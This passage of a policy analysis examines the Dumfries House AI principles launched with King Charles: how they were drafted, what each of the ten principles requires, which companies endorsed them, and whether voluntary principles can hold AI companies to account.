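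Secrecy also lets a company that fought a principle for eleven weeks share credit equally with the company that proposed it, since both can welcome it on the day of publication. The participants will remember which side each company took, and any officials who took part probably will too. That would leave the public knowing less than the government about these companies, though both have an interest in watching them.

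Because no draft was published, people who were not invited could not comment before the text was final. The principles call for the burdens of AI to be shared fairly, and people who live near a proposed development would carry some of those burdens. The campaigners at Prestwick, for example, might have wanted to say what "fairly" should mean. Someone in the discussions may well have spoken up for people like them, but no one outside can find out.

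These drawbacks matter more because Ditchley presents the principles as a framework to guide choices, not just a record of a conversation, and the King has asked for them to be put into practice. People have a stronger claim to know how a text came about when they give it more weight.

### How Asilomar did it

Organisers can reveal a good deal about how they arrived at a set of principles without exposing anyone, as an earlier example shows. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar in California for more than a hundred AI researchers, executives and scholars from other fields. Hassabis took part in both exercises. The conference produced 23 principles, and the institute published an account of how it had arrived at them.

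The institute's staff began by collecting recent reports on the benefits and risks of AI and listing their recommendations for what society should do. They condensed the list into draft principles, sent these to the attendees with a survey before the conference, and revised them based on the replies. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, improved some, added others and in a few cases wrote competing versions of the same one. The institute then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept a principle only if at least 90% of them agreed with it.

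A reader of the Asilomar principles therefore knows who wrote the first draft, when other people could change it and how much support each sentence in the final text had. The institute disclosed this without publishing who voted against what. Ditchley's launch statement contains nothing comparable.

The procedure was open but still had faults. The institute chose the attendees, so 90% of them may be a small share of the people with a reasonable view. It also wrote the first draft, which gave it considerable influence over what the groups discussed. The attendees answered as individuals, which is easier than answering for a company, so agreement from a scientist at Google did not commit Google to anything.

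That last difference makes the 90% rule hard to transfer. Among a hundred people, a principle can survive ten objections, so no single person can block a strong sentence. Among the six companies that Ditchley named in December, one objection would bring support down to 83%, so a 90% rule would require unanimity and the most reluctant company could again veto a principle. Ditchley could have counted all the participants equally, which would have let about three out of 30 object without blocking a principle. But if two of the three had been OpenAI and Nvidia, it would have been odd to describe the result as collectively championed.

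So Ditchley had a fair reason not to copy the vote, but less reason to keep quiet about the procedure. Under its usual rule, only who said what is confidential. A note in the style of its conference reports could therefore name the contributors, give the number of drafts, explain how Ditchley decided the text was final, and list the main objections without attribution. Readers would then learn which sentences had been softened, though not which company had softened them.

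## What the ten principles say

The published text is five pages long and has ten headings. Notes under each heading, called "practical implications", describe what the principle would mean in practice. Few people would object to the headings, and most of the demands that a company or government might find awkward are in the notes.

The wording in the table comes from Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), an explainer published the day after the launch. No heading specifies who must act, so the last column is an inference.

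| No. | Heading | Verb | Who would mostly have to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | AI "is an essential engine of human progress" | is | nobody |
| 2 | "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" | is | companies building the most capable systems |
| 3 | AI "must serve human beings and the environment" | must | companies, and whoever puts AI to use |
| 4 | Power "carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable" | should | companies and governments |
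| 5 | Human accountability "must hold where stakes are ultimate" | must | armies, courts, hospitals and their suppliers |
| 6 | The principles "apply to the physical world as well as the digital" | apply | makers and operators of robots and vehicles |
| 7 | AI "should be safe, honest, and transparent by design" | should | companies |
| 8 | Benefits and burdens "should be shared fairly" | should | companies and governments |
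| 9 | AI "can and should expand opportunities for fulfilling work" that supports human dignity | can and should | employers, companies and governments |
| 10 | AI "can and should expand the benefits of education" for young and disadvantaged people | can and should | schools, companies and governments |

Constantin's paraphrase covers the same ten points, and The Straits Times gives several of them in identical words, so the list is probably right. The practical implications are less certain. Thesis9's account of them comes from Politico, and several more appear only in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026), a short article on a small technology site. Both accounts are paraphrases, so the original clauses may be somewhat stronger or weaker.

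### Verbs and missing subjects

Only two of the ten headings contain "must", the one on serving people and the environment and the one on human accountability. Three contain "should", two contain "can and should", and the other three are plain statements.

In internet standards, "must" usually marks an absolute requirement, while "should" marks something an engineer may skip for a good reason. Nobody has said whether the verbs in the principles were chosen with the same care. The Associated Press, in its report for ABC News, says AI "must" be safe, honest and transparent, but five other accounts of that heading use "should", which is probably correct. With "should", a company that releases a product with a known safety problem can argue that it had good reasons.

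Leaving out who is responsible in the headings matters more than the choice of verbs. "AI" is the grammatical subject of five headings, but software can't owe anyone a duty, so somebody has to turn "AI must serve" into an instruction to a person or an organisation. For a hospital's diagnostic tool, that could be the chip maker, the developer of the underlying model, the firm that adapted the model for medicine, or the hospital. If the tool harms a patient, each of them can agree with the principle and blame one of the others.

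In its launch statement, the Ditchley Foundation describes the principles as values and limits "against which we might judge our choices". Constantin takes "we" to mean companies and governments, which is sensible because they make most of the large choices. But "we" could also include a headteacher buying software or an ordinary user.

A clause is specific enough to break if an outsider could describe conduct that violates it and identify who was responsible. Most of the headings are too vague to meet that standard, but a few of the practical implications meet it fairly well.

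### Progress and prudence

The first principle makes a claim about the world and doesn't call for any action. The claim is quite strong, because "essential" implies that human progress would suffer without AI. Someone who wants to stop the development of more capable systems altogether would find it hard to support. The Dumfries House Principles begin with this claim and so assume from the start that AI development will continue. The other nine principles are mostly about how it should do so.

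The second principle, on prudence at the frontier, has no "must" or "should" either, which helps to explain why people on both sides of the September argument about speed could accept it. Prudence could mean testing a model for a few more weeks before release, which would do the company little harm, or never training the model, which could make the company lose its position in the market.

The ABC News report is slightly more specific than the headings. It says the guidelines recognise AI's transformative power but call on developers to address its unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". Only the last three words are a quotation. If the rest is an accurate paraphrase, this clause, unlike the headings, specifies who has to act. A developer could break it by ignoring such risks entirely, but the reported wording sets no minimum effort, so even a large company with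 only two safety researchers could claim to be addressing them.

Red lines would make prudence much easier to check. A red line is something developers agree not to do whatever the benefits, such as giving people serious help with biological weapons or building AI that can copy itself to other computers without permission. The scientists who met at Ditchley Park in 2023 called for red lines in general terms. At the series' next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants wrote specific ones. One, which a laboratory could test a model against, was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

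Such limits, like a slowdown, work best when countries agree on them. An international convention has banned biological weapons since the 1970s, but there is no comparable treaty on self-replicating AI. None of the ten headings contains such a limit or a call for governments to agree on one. Neither Thesis9 nor Faisal reports one among the practical implications, but both are selective, so the five pages may well include some.

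### Serving people and the environment

The third principle has the strongest verb but one of the vaguest objects. Almost every product serves some human beings, if only its owners. A system built purely to hurt people would break the principle, and one that made money by making its users miserable might too. Systems that fall between these and an obviously useful product leave a lot of room for argument.

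The principle also includes both people and the environment without ranking them. Suppose a company wants to build a data centre for medical research in a place short of water. The research would serve people but the building would harm the local environment, and the heading provides no basis for choosing between them. D'Cruz describes the framework as "human-centred and environmentally conscious", which suggests that people come first when the two conflict, but that is an interpretation by the King's Foundation.

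To "serve" the environment also means more than to avoid damaging it. A company that powered its data centres with clean electricity and recycled all its cooling water would do little harm, but it's not obvious that its AI would be serving the environment. The AI might have to help forecast floods or protect a forest, for example. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, took the weaker reading in the Ditchley Foundation statement. He said that, as the principles outline, it was vital to develop AI in a way that does not damage the environment. Companies will probably read "serve" as he did, since that reading is easier to satisfy.

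### Power

The fourth heading does not specify whose power it concerns. Constantin takes it to mean power over the technology, such as a company's control of a leading model. In Faisal's version, no person, company or country should gain unchecked power through the technology. These concerns differ because a government that bought ordinary software and used it to watch all its citizens would gain a lot of power through AI without having any special power over it.

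Faisal's version is better for holding someone to account, because it names three kinds of actor and includes governments. Even so, it would be hard to tell when anyone had broken it, because power builds up gradually and "unchecked" is a matter of degree. A chief executive who answers to a board, and a board that answers to shareholders, can claim to be accountable, although the public has no say in what either does. The heading would be much more demanding if it meant accountability to courts, parliaments or the people affected, but its wording doesn't make that clear.

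Several contributors to the principles work for companies that already hold this sort of power. It is mildly encouraging that they accepted the heading, but it would be more encouraging if the heading specified who should check those companies.

### Decisions that stay with a human

The most definite clause in any account of the document concerns life and liberty. According to Faisal, a human must make any decision to kill, convict, or deny someone care or freedom. Most of these words describe acts that an outsider can recognise, unlike "serve" or "fairly". A court that let software return a guilty verdict would break the clause, as would an army whose drones chose people to kill with no human involved.

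The clause still allows AI in war and criminal justice. A soldier could use AI to find a target, or a judge to summarise the evidence, provided a person made the decision.

The rule that the decision to kill must stay with a human appears stricter than some existing policy. The US Department of Defense requires that its weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but officials have explained that this doesn't always mean a person controlling the weapon at the moment it fires. It is unclear from Faisal's summary whether an officer would comply with the rule by sending a drone to patrol an area for an hour and attack anyone who matches a description. The officer would have authorised the attacks, but the software would select the people to kill.

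A similar problem affects the other decisions, because people tend to accept automated advice, especially when they are busy. Psychologists call this automation bias. An official who approves 300 recommendations in a morning keeps the decisions in human hands mostly in name. To exercise real judgment, the official would need time to look at each case, the information behind the recommendation, and the authority to reject it without getting into trouble. A company could design its product to support this, for instance by showing the evidence before the recommendation.

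"Deny care" is the least clear of the four, because health systems often ration treatment by delay. Software that moves a patient from tenth to two-hundredth on a waiting list delays care without formally denying it.

Most of the organisations that make these decisions are public bodies or hospitals. The clause therefore restricts the AI companies' customers more than the companies themselves, which may have made it easier for the companies to support. Read strictly, it would also stop a company from selling a system that it knows a customer will use to make such decisions automatically. Faisal doesn't report whether the text covers suppliers.

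Sources word the heading above these decisions differently. In the table, human accountability must hold *where* stakes are ultimate. In the ABC News version, humans must always control the technology *because* the stakes are ultimate, which would cover every use of AI, however minor. The narrower wording is more plausible, as Constantin and The Straits Times both limit the principle to the highest stakes or the greatest consequences. Accountability also differs from control, since a commander can be punished for what an autonomous weapon did without having been able to stop it.

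### Appeals to a human

A second clause covers more decisions but offers a weaker safeguard. According to Thesis 9, people should have a human to appeal to if AI is "involved in the most consequential decisions", for example in education, health, security or justice.

The two clauses fit together reasonably well. A human has to make the gravest decisions, since an appeal cannot help someone who has already died. Software may apparently play a large part in other serious decisions, as long as a person can review the result. But the clauses overlap awkwardly, because health and justice appear in both. Someone has to determine whether an insurer's refusal to pay for an operation is a denial of care, which a human must decide, or only a consequential decision that the patient may appeal.

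The appeal clause covers more decisions than the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to human intervention mainly where software has made an important decision on its own. The clause applies whenever AI is "involved", which would include a university admissions officer rejecting an applicant after reading an AI summary. Unlike the European right, though, the clause is not backed by regulators or fines.

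A school system that used AI to exclude pupils and gave their parents no way to reach a person would clearly breach this clause, and the parents would know whom to blame. But Thesis9's summary sets no deadline for hearing an appeal and doesn't require that the person hearing it be able to overturn the result. It also leaves open who decides which decisions are "most consequential". The institution would probably decide this itself, at least at first, and would have an interest in keeping the number small.

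People also can't appeal against something they don't know about, so the clause depends on institutions disclosing when they have used AI. That requirement would have to come from the seventh principle, which calls for transparency.

### Robots and cars

The sixth principle extends the other nine to machines that move and act in the world. Faisal gives robots and self-driving cars as examples. The principle adds no duty of its own, but it is useful because a company might otherwise claim that principles written with chatbots in mind didn't apply to its delivery robot.

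It could also be read, together with the clause on killing, as ruling out self-driving cars. A car that can't avoid a crash may swerve in a way that kills one person and saves another, with no time for a human to decide. The clause presumably refers only to deliberate killing, by a weapon for instance, since a ban on self-driving cars seems unlikely in principles that describe AI as essential to progress.

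Accountability after the event is more realistic for cars, and law can be much more precise about it than the principles are. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how an authorised self-driving car behaves, while the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Household robots have no equivalent arrangement, so the principle would leave the maker, the software developer and the owner to argue over who is responsible.

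### Safety, honesty and children

*Dumfries House Principles*, an article by the news desk of the IT company KBY Technologies, argues that almost any product could meet the seventh heading's standard of "safe, honest and transparent by design" because nobody has said what the test is.

This criticism is largely right about safety. A car can be safe by the standards of 1970 and dangerous by those of today, and without a threshold sellers can define the word as they like. The criticism is less fair to the rest of the heading. Most people would recognise without a technical standard that a chatbot is not honest if it tells a sincere questioner it is human, and that a company is not transparent if it hides the use of AI from the people it affects. "By design" helps a little too, because it implies that a company should build these qualities in from the start rather than only fix problems after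 complaints.

In the Ditchley Foundation statement, Lazar said that turning the principles into engineering practice would require clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design through use to decommissioning. Engineers would also need to test systems, keep monitoring them as they change, and be equipped to intervene when something goes wrong. An auditor could check most of these requirements, but they are Lazar's account of what should follow from the principles. He said it was "on us", meaning engineers, to do the work.

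Under Thesis 9 of the notes, children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation by AI. The clause is most useful against products whose makers profit from users' attention. A clear case would be a companion chatbot that told a lonely twelve-year-old it would be hurt if she logged off, and its maker would be the natural one to blame.

Milder cases are harder to judge. A language app that cheerfully reminds a child to practise is trying to change the child's behaviour, but few parents would call that manipulation. The term needs a definition, such as influence that exploits a weakness or hides its purpose. The European Union's AI Act has a narrower rule that is easier to apply. It bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The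 clause in the principles covers more conduct than the Act does, but makes it easier for a company to deny wrongdoing.

Companies would also have to find out which users are children. Checking ages properly means collecting documents or images from everyone, which many adults would dislike. A company could avoid these checks by giving every user the stronger protection, though Thesis 9 mentions no such requirement.

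### Data centres and fair shares

According to Faisal, the costs to be shared fairly include AI's use of energy, water and land. This makes the eighth principle more concrete than its heading, since a company can measure these and publish the figures. The principle still needs a standard of fairness, which could be to split the costs equally, charge those who benefit most, or compensate whoever loses. A company that paid a village for the noise of its cooling fans would meet the third standard but might meet neither of the others.

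Data centres are the obvious difficulty, because people across the world use the AI but only those nearby have to live with the building. The notes acknowledge a growing local backlash. According to Thesis9, the notes warn that a project may not be sustainable, "environmentally or politically", if it harms the environment or its developers fail to engage the community.

The warning is weaker than it first appears because it calls for engagement, not consent. A developer can hold public meetings, listen to every objection and still build exactly what it had planned. A requirement for consent would let a community refuse, but Thesis9's account does not mention one. "May not be sustainable" is also a prediction about careless developers, not a commitment. A company that ignored the neighbours and still got its data centre built would prove the prediction wrong in that case, but it would not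 have broken a promise.

The prediction could still influence behaviour. An executive who doesn't care much about water or fairness may care about planning delays, and a warning that opposition can stop a project gives them a selfish reason to consult people early. Campaigners like those at Prestwick in September would want more than this, but companies at least understand the argument.

### Work and education

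The last two headings contain the phrase "can and should". "Can" is a claim about what the technology makes possible, and "should" is a recommendation that somebody bring it about. The first claim is easy to accept. For example, AI could help a nurse spend less time on paperwork and more with patients. Whether it does depends on whether the hospital uses the saved hours for patients or cuts the number of nurses.

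Faisal reports a more specific demand, that AI should create good jobs and protect the entry-level roles in which young people start. Entry-level roles probably get special mention because junior staff often learn their trade by doing routine work that AI does cheaply. A law firm that stops hiring trainees saves money now but may be short of experienced lawyers in fifteen years. Each firm also has a reason to hire people whom other firms have trained, so leaving training to individual employers is unlikely to work very well.

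AI companies don't control most entry-level jobs. They can keep hiring junior staff and design products that help beginners learn, but other employers decide whether to replace their own trainees. Governments could change the incentives with subsidies or taxes. The clause as reported mentions none of these groups and gives no number of jobs, so only an extreme case would look like a clear breach, such as a contributor to the principles abolishing all its own entry-level jobs.

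The education principle is similar but a little less contentious. Faisal and Constantin both describe it as widening access, and Faisal adds that poorer young people especially should gain. The heading refers to the *benefits* of education, which is a better target. A school can give every pupil an AI tutor and find that most of them use it to avoid doing their homework and so learn less. A company that took the heading literally would therefore have to measure what pupils learned, and whether poorer pupils gained as much as richer ones, before it could claim to follow the principle.

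### What Ditchley leaves open

The Ditchley Foundation says the aim of the principles "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". The principles rest on the idea that a better future depends on responsible technology, with humanity remaining "the author of the human story". Ditchley hopes they will increase trust in AI by making clear what the technology could achieve and what responsibilities follow. According to KBY Technologies, the Royal Academy of Engineering takes a similar view and sees the principles as complementing work by companies, universities, civil society and governments.

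Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the initiative in The Straits Times because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values, people's relationship with technology and international cooperation. His view has some merit, because a law made in 2026 may fit the systems of 2030 badly, while a principle about who should decide to convict someone will probably still make sense.

Several of the practical implications would need law to work, however. An AI company can't give a defendant the right to appeal against a court's decision, and a voluntary text can't stop an army from using an autonomous weapon. The five-page text doesn't prescribe a regulatory system, so supporters can quote it whether they want governments to write such laws or hope they won't.

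Ditchley leaves some philosophical questions unresolved, including AI's "ultimate form", a phrase it doesn't explain. This probably refers to whether AI will remain a tool, come to pursue its own aims, or perhaps even become conscious. The third principle, "AI must serve human beings", fits poorly with leaving that question open. It is a reasonable demand to make of a tool. But read literally, the heading would also make a servant of a future system that could suffer, and people would have to ask whether they owed that system anything in return.

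The other open question is how people would see themselves once they were no longer the only advanced intelligence. This bears on the ninth principle, which links human dignity to fulfilling work. Many people take pride in being good at something difficult. If a machine does it better, they may need to find that pride in something else, such as caring for others or making things for their own sake. Expanding opportunities for work could then be the wrong goal for the principle to set.

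## The launch, and who endorsed the principles

In its announcement on Friday 4 December, Ditchley named six companies whose people had contributed and included statements of support from OpenAI and the Royal Academy of Engineering. It did not list any company as having adopted the text. Journalists therefore described the companies' position in their own words, which ranged from "developed with" to "signatories".

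### The reception

Prime Minister Andy Burnham and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended the King's reception at Buckingham Palace. The two were photographed walking with the King, according to Geo News' *King Charles, Andy Burnham integrate AI with Buckingham Palace* (2026). Representatives of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic also attended the launch, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The evidence that Microsoft and Amazon attended is a little weaker. The Ditchley Foundation listed both among the companies at the reception, but it issued its announcement that same day and may have worked from the invitation list.

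Constantin said the reception was for people who had worked on the principles. That is probably too narrow, because there is no sign that Burnham worked on them. Ditchley also expected guests from the "wider conversation around responsible and ethical AI", which could cover almost anyone prominent in the field. Attending the palace reception is therefore poor evidence that a guest contributed to the text.

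Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the best-known industry guest in September, reportedly did not attend the launch. Other coverage is consistent with this. The Associated Press mentioned Nvidia's representatives without naming any, and Reuters, in The Straits Times, mentioned Huang only as a guest at the earlier meeting. His absence is likely but not certain, since reporters would probably have mentioned the head of the world's leading AI chip company if he had been there. It shows little about Nvidia's opinion of the principles, because the company sent other people.

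Salesforce, an American business-software company, and Arm, a British chip designer, also reportedly had people at the reception. Neither is among the six companies that Ditchley named or the four that the Associated Press named. The reports are unconfirmed but plausible, since Ditchley's announcement also mentions "other major technology companies". Salesforce's name appears in the web address of the published principles, but this is presumably because Ditchley stores the document on Salesforce's software, and it isn't evidence that the company supports them.

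Burnham's attendance is hard to interpret. He wanted a global agreement on AI, and the reception was a useful place to meet AI executives. Attending was also a courtesy to the King. Reuters quoted his warning about AI on the Monday but nothing from him on the principles, so there is little basis for saying that the British government endorsed them.

### "Machina Carta"

By Saturday morning the principles had the nickname "Machina Carta". Thesis9 traces the phrase to The Times and notes that it did not come from the document. The name is a pun on Magna Carta, the 1215 charter in which King John accepted limits on royal power. *Machina* is Latin for machine.

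Thesis9 argues that the comparison has limits, because Magna Carta was a negotiated settlement with real consequences for those who signed it, whereas companies helped draft the 2026 text. The roles are also reversed, since armed barons forced limits on the king in 1215, while the king in 2026 asked companies he had no power over to accept them.

No company is known to have formally endorsed the Dumfries House Principles. Nobody signed Magna Carta, but King John's officials attached his seal to it, which showed, as a signature would now, that he had accepted the text. The seal didn't make him keep his word, and about ten weeks later the Pope annulled the charter at his request. But it left no doubt about what John had agreed to and then rejected.

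### Four grades of support

There are four levels of evidence that a company or person supported the principles: attending the September meeting, contributing to the later talks, attending the launch, and publicly stating support. A fair test of each is whether a company that disliked the final text would have done the same.

Attendance in September does not count as endorsement of the principles, because there was no text yet. Huang's journey to Ayrshire showed that he was willing to discuss AI with the King, but not what he thought of the ten principles published eleven weeks later.

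Contributing to the talks is slightly better evidence, since a company that sends people takes the project fairly seriously. But a company may also join to weaken a text that worries it. Ditchley carefully referred to "participants from" the six companies, not to the companies themselves. At its ordinary events, people speak only for themselves. If the same custom applied in the autumn, Ditchley could truthfully have named Amazon because one employee took part, whether or not Amazon's management had approved any of the text.

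A company's attendance at the launch suggests that it found the principles acceptable, but not much more. Guests knew what the event was celebrating, so a company that thought the principles harmful would have had a reason to decline. But few people decline an invitation to Buckingham Palace, and a company's absence would have attracted questions.

A public statement is much stronger evidence because a named person is speaking about a finished document, usually with an employer's approval, and anyone can quote the words later. In the table, "not reported" means only that the main accounts don't mention something, so it may still have happened.

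| Company or person | September meeting | Autumn talks | Launch | Public support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Sarah Friar, finance chief | contributed | present | George Osborne: "We welcome" the principles |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | contributed | Hassabis | Hassabis: "important initiative" |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | contributed | present, reportedly without Huang | not reported |
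| Anthropic | unnamed representatives | contributed | present | not reported |
| Microsoft | not reported | contributed | present, according to Ditchley | not reported |
| Amazon | not reported | contributed | present, according to Ditchley | not reported |
| Salesforce and Arm | not reported | not reported | reported but unconfirmed | not reported |
| British government | Kanishka Narayan, AI minister | unclear | Andy Burnham | not reported |
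| Paolo Benanti, Vatican adviser | almost certainly present | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Tim Berners-Lee | not reported | not reported | not reported | "timely" |
| Royal Academy of Engineering | not reported | not reported | not reported | Sir John Lazar: "welcome contribution" |
| King's Foundation | host | not reported | not reported | "welcomes the publication" |

### What the supporters said

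George Osborne, a former British chancellor of the exchequer, runs OpenAI's work with national governments. In Ditchley's announcement, he said "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles for AI" and thanked the King for his leadership. This is the clearest endorsement from any company, because Osborne named the document, almost certainly meant OpenAI by "we", and gave the statement to the organisers for publication.

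He also said those building AI had a duty to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress" and that humans never lose control of AI. Taken at face value, this is stricter than the principle that prudence at the frontier is common sense, because it requires a developer to slow down whenever its safety work falls behind. But Osborne was describing a duty of the whole industry. He did not promise that OpenAI would follow the ten principles, change a product because of them or report on its progress.

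Endorsing the principles probably required little of OpenAI. LaCasse links to a policy statement that the company had published days earlier, which was also about people remaining in control. Osborne could therefore welcome the principles without taking a new position. He may still have been sincere, but his statement is poor evidence that the talks changed OpenAI's views.

The Associated Press reported that Hassabis called the principles an "important initiative" and then spoke mostly about the dangers. He saw "real and serious risks" and said that researchers needed time and space to get the science right, and that the time left to do so was shrinking. He also wanted "an order of magnitude more resources and talent" for research on safety and security. According to Thesis9, he thought the principles began to address questions that society can't leave to technologists alone.

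An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this is the most measurable remark in the launch coverage. A laboratory could count its safety researchers today and again in a year. However, Hassabis did not say who should provide the money and people, and none of the principles is known to include such a number. His company could provide some of the increase on its own.

The weight of his support depends partly on his job, which reports describe differently. Geo News and Faisal call him chief executive of Google DeepMind, while The Straits Times and LaCasse call him its founder and chairman. A photo caption in *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (McElroy, 2026) describes him as chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind.

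Demis Hassabis is very probably DeepMind's chairman. A caption in Gioino (2026), *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players*, already called him its chair in September, so the December report is not the only source for the title. He can hold that post while running Isomorphic Labs. He was DeepMind's chief executive for many years, and reports that still call him that are probably out of date.

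A chair normally leaves daily management to others, so Hassabis may not decide how DeepMind applies the principles, though as a founder he presumably has a lot of influence. His praise also doesn't commit the rest of Google, a far larger business that sells advertising and cloud computing. LaCasse's list has Google, but Ditchley named Google DeepMind.

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, called the principles a "timely" step. The Associated Press quoted only that one word. His opinion is useful because he was not speaking for any of the six companies, but he could call the step timely and still think it too small. The coverage doesn't show what he thought of any particular principle.

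The other endorsements came from people who do not run AI companies. D'Cruz welcomed the principles on behalf of the King's Foundation, which was expected because it is the King's own charity. Lazar's welcome had more substance, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the principles while criticising how companies behave. Although these endorsers can vouch for the quality of the text, they can't promise that a developer will follow it.

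Ditchley's announcement included no statement from Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft or Amazon, and neither The Straits Times nor LaCasse quoted anyone from these companies on the principles. Any of them may still have welcomed the text on its own website or on social media.

Their absence from the announcement is still slightly informative, because an organisation launching a set of principles usually wants as many famous supporters as possible, and people from all four companies had contributed to the work. Perhaps Ditchley asked and they declined. But it may have wanted only one company in a short press release, or a company's lawyers may not have cleared a quotation in time. Anthropic, at least, was not avoiding the subject of AI regulation, since it had published its own views days before.

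### Did anyone sign?

The BBC's headline, according to Thesis9, was that tech giants "agree to 10 rules for AI development". LaCasse, writing for the IAPP, a professional body for people who work in privacy, went further and wrote that developers had signed on, called them signatories and referred to "the signing of the principles". LaCasse credited the list of signatories to the BBC, though the word "signatories" may be LaCasse's own. Faisal, however, reported that the principles carry "no list of signatories".

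Faisal is almost certainly right. Ditchley did not mention a signing in its announcement, and neither did Reuters in its report on the reception. If rival AI companies had signed a charter in front of the King, the photograph would have been widely published. The word "signatories" is most likely loose language. People often say that a company has "signed up to" something when they mean that it approves, and Thesis9 itself uses "signatories" in an article about how the principles are voluntary.

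"Agree" is easier to defend. If Ditchley kept revising the text until none of the companies objected, their people did agree on the wording. But readers told that companies agreed *to* ten *rules* will think the companies promised to obey them. Nobody has reported such a promise, and even Osborne's statement does not amount to one.

The Press Association, a British news agency, reported that royal sources had another interpretation, treating taking part and attending as voluntary support. This view has some merit, because the companies' representatives knew they were working on a text for people to champion in public, and a company that strongly objected could have asked Ditchley to leave its name out. No company is reported to have complained afterwards.

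However, this interpretation comes from the hosts, who benefit from a long list of supporters, and no company is known to have accepted it. It would also count a guest who came out of curiosity as a supporter in the same sense as Osborne. And it lets a company take credit for supporting the principles in December and explain later that it was only a guest. Participation and attendance are decent evidence that a company did not reject the text, but they aren't enough to show that the company endorsed it.

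The evidence supports only the claims that people from at least six companies helped develop the principles and that OpenAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly supported them. Reuters' phrase "developed with" is accurate for all six companies.

### The Rome Call

Companies have signed a text like this before. On 28 February 2020 the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the Pope on bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, signed it, as did an executive vice-president of IBM, the head of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, an Italian minister and the academy's president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia. The Rome Call's six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

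In both the Rome Call and the Dumfries House Principles, a figure with moral authority but no power over technology companies lent his standing to a short list of values. Pope Francis didn't sign the Rome Call, and the King is not known to have signed anything in 2026. Francis was too unwell to give his speech at the launch, so Paglia read it for him. The Rome Call is also voluntary, and no regulator enforces it. Benanti, the Vatican adviser who almost certainly came to Dumfries House in September, helped to develop the Rome Call, so he knew how a signed version could work.

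The Rome Call's signatures let anyone find out that Microsoft accepted it, who did so on the company's behalf, when, and in what words. They also show that neither Google nor Amazon was among the first signatories. The same questions about who accepted the text, and how, remain open for the Dumfries House Principles.

But signatures may have kept the group small. Only two technology companies signed on the first day, while Ditchley could name six, several of them direct rivals. If Ditchley had asked for signatures, each company's lawyers would have reviewed every sentence, and a single refusal could have dominated the news coverage. Leaving the text unsigned may well have been necessary to get Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to support the same wording, or at least not oppose it. Microsoft's signature in 2020 shows that such companies can be willing to sign a statement of values when asked,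 but it is not public whether anyone asked them to in 2026.

A signed text can also gain supporters later. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call in January 2023, as did the network equipment maker Cisco in April 2024. Ditchley's announcement describes no way for a company that missed the autumn talks to join the Dumfries House Principles, or for one of the six to withdraw.

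## Whether voluntary principles can hold companies to account

No court can enforce the Dumfries House Principles, and nobody is known to be responsible for checking whether companies follow them. In its announcement, the Ditchley Foundation named no monitoring body, asked no company to report on its progress and set no date for reviewing the text. The five-page document may provide for some of this, but none of the main accounts mentions it. Faisal reports that the principles create no enforcement mechanism, and Thesis9 says they carry no penalties, so LaCasse seems too cautious in writing that it was unclear whether they were binding.

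The lack of a reporting duty probably matters most. Bad publicity can change a company's behaviour without any law, but journalists and campaigners first have to find out what the company did. The lack of a review date matters too, because AI changes so quickly. According to Thesis9, the King said the principles were not, and could never be, the final word, but without a review date they stay as they are until somebody decides to reopen them.

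The commitments that AI developers made to the Trump administration in September are a useful comparison. LaCasse reports that the White House's AI task force has now agreed deadlines with the developers for four of these commitments. Companies should have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance review committees by 31 January 2027. It is unclear what will happen to a company that misses a deadline, but from 1 January anyone can ask a developer the yes-or-no question of whether it has a safety team.

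### Russell's criticism and two replies

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-convened the 2023 meeting at Ditchley Park and heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles. But he told the BBC, according to a summary by Thesis9, that companies could not keep acting as though they alone decided what happens. He cited as evidence recent cyber-attacks and warnings that AI could soon undermine the encryption that protects data online. He also thought governments had been trying to attract AI firms with incentives while the firms warned that their products were dangerous.

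The encryption example supports him. That same week, according to Faisal, the US National Security Agency urged AI laboratories to pause some of their cryptography research. The agency can appeal to the principle that prudence at the frontier is common sense, but a laboratory can still refuse if it thinks the research is valuable or that a rival will do it anyway.

Ditchley replies that the principles were meant to frame choices, not to regulate. That is a fair answer to critics who call the principles a failed regulation, but it doesn't really answer Russell, because a company that judges its own choices against a set of values still makes the decisions itself.

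Thesis9 replies more convincingly that critics can quote a public text back at the companies, at little cost and without a regulator. If a company that welcomed the principles later sells a system with no way to appeal to a human, or aims manipulative designs at children, campaigners can point to the clause it has breached, as can politicians who want a new law.

A voluntary principle can hold a company to account only if it is specific, the company clearly accepted it, and outsiders can see what the company did. European Union consumer law has a similar test. A business that breaks a code of conduct may be misleading its customers, but only if it has told them it is bound by the code and the commitment is firm and verifiable. No company is known to have told its customers that it is bound by the Dumfries House Principles, and most of the ten headings would not count as firm and verifiable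 commitments. Critics of OpenAI can, however, quote George Osborne's welcome of the principles.

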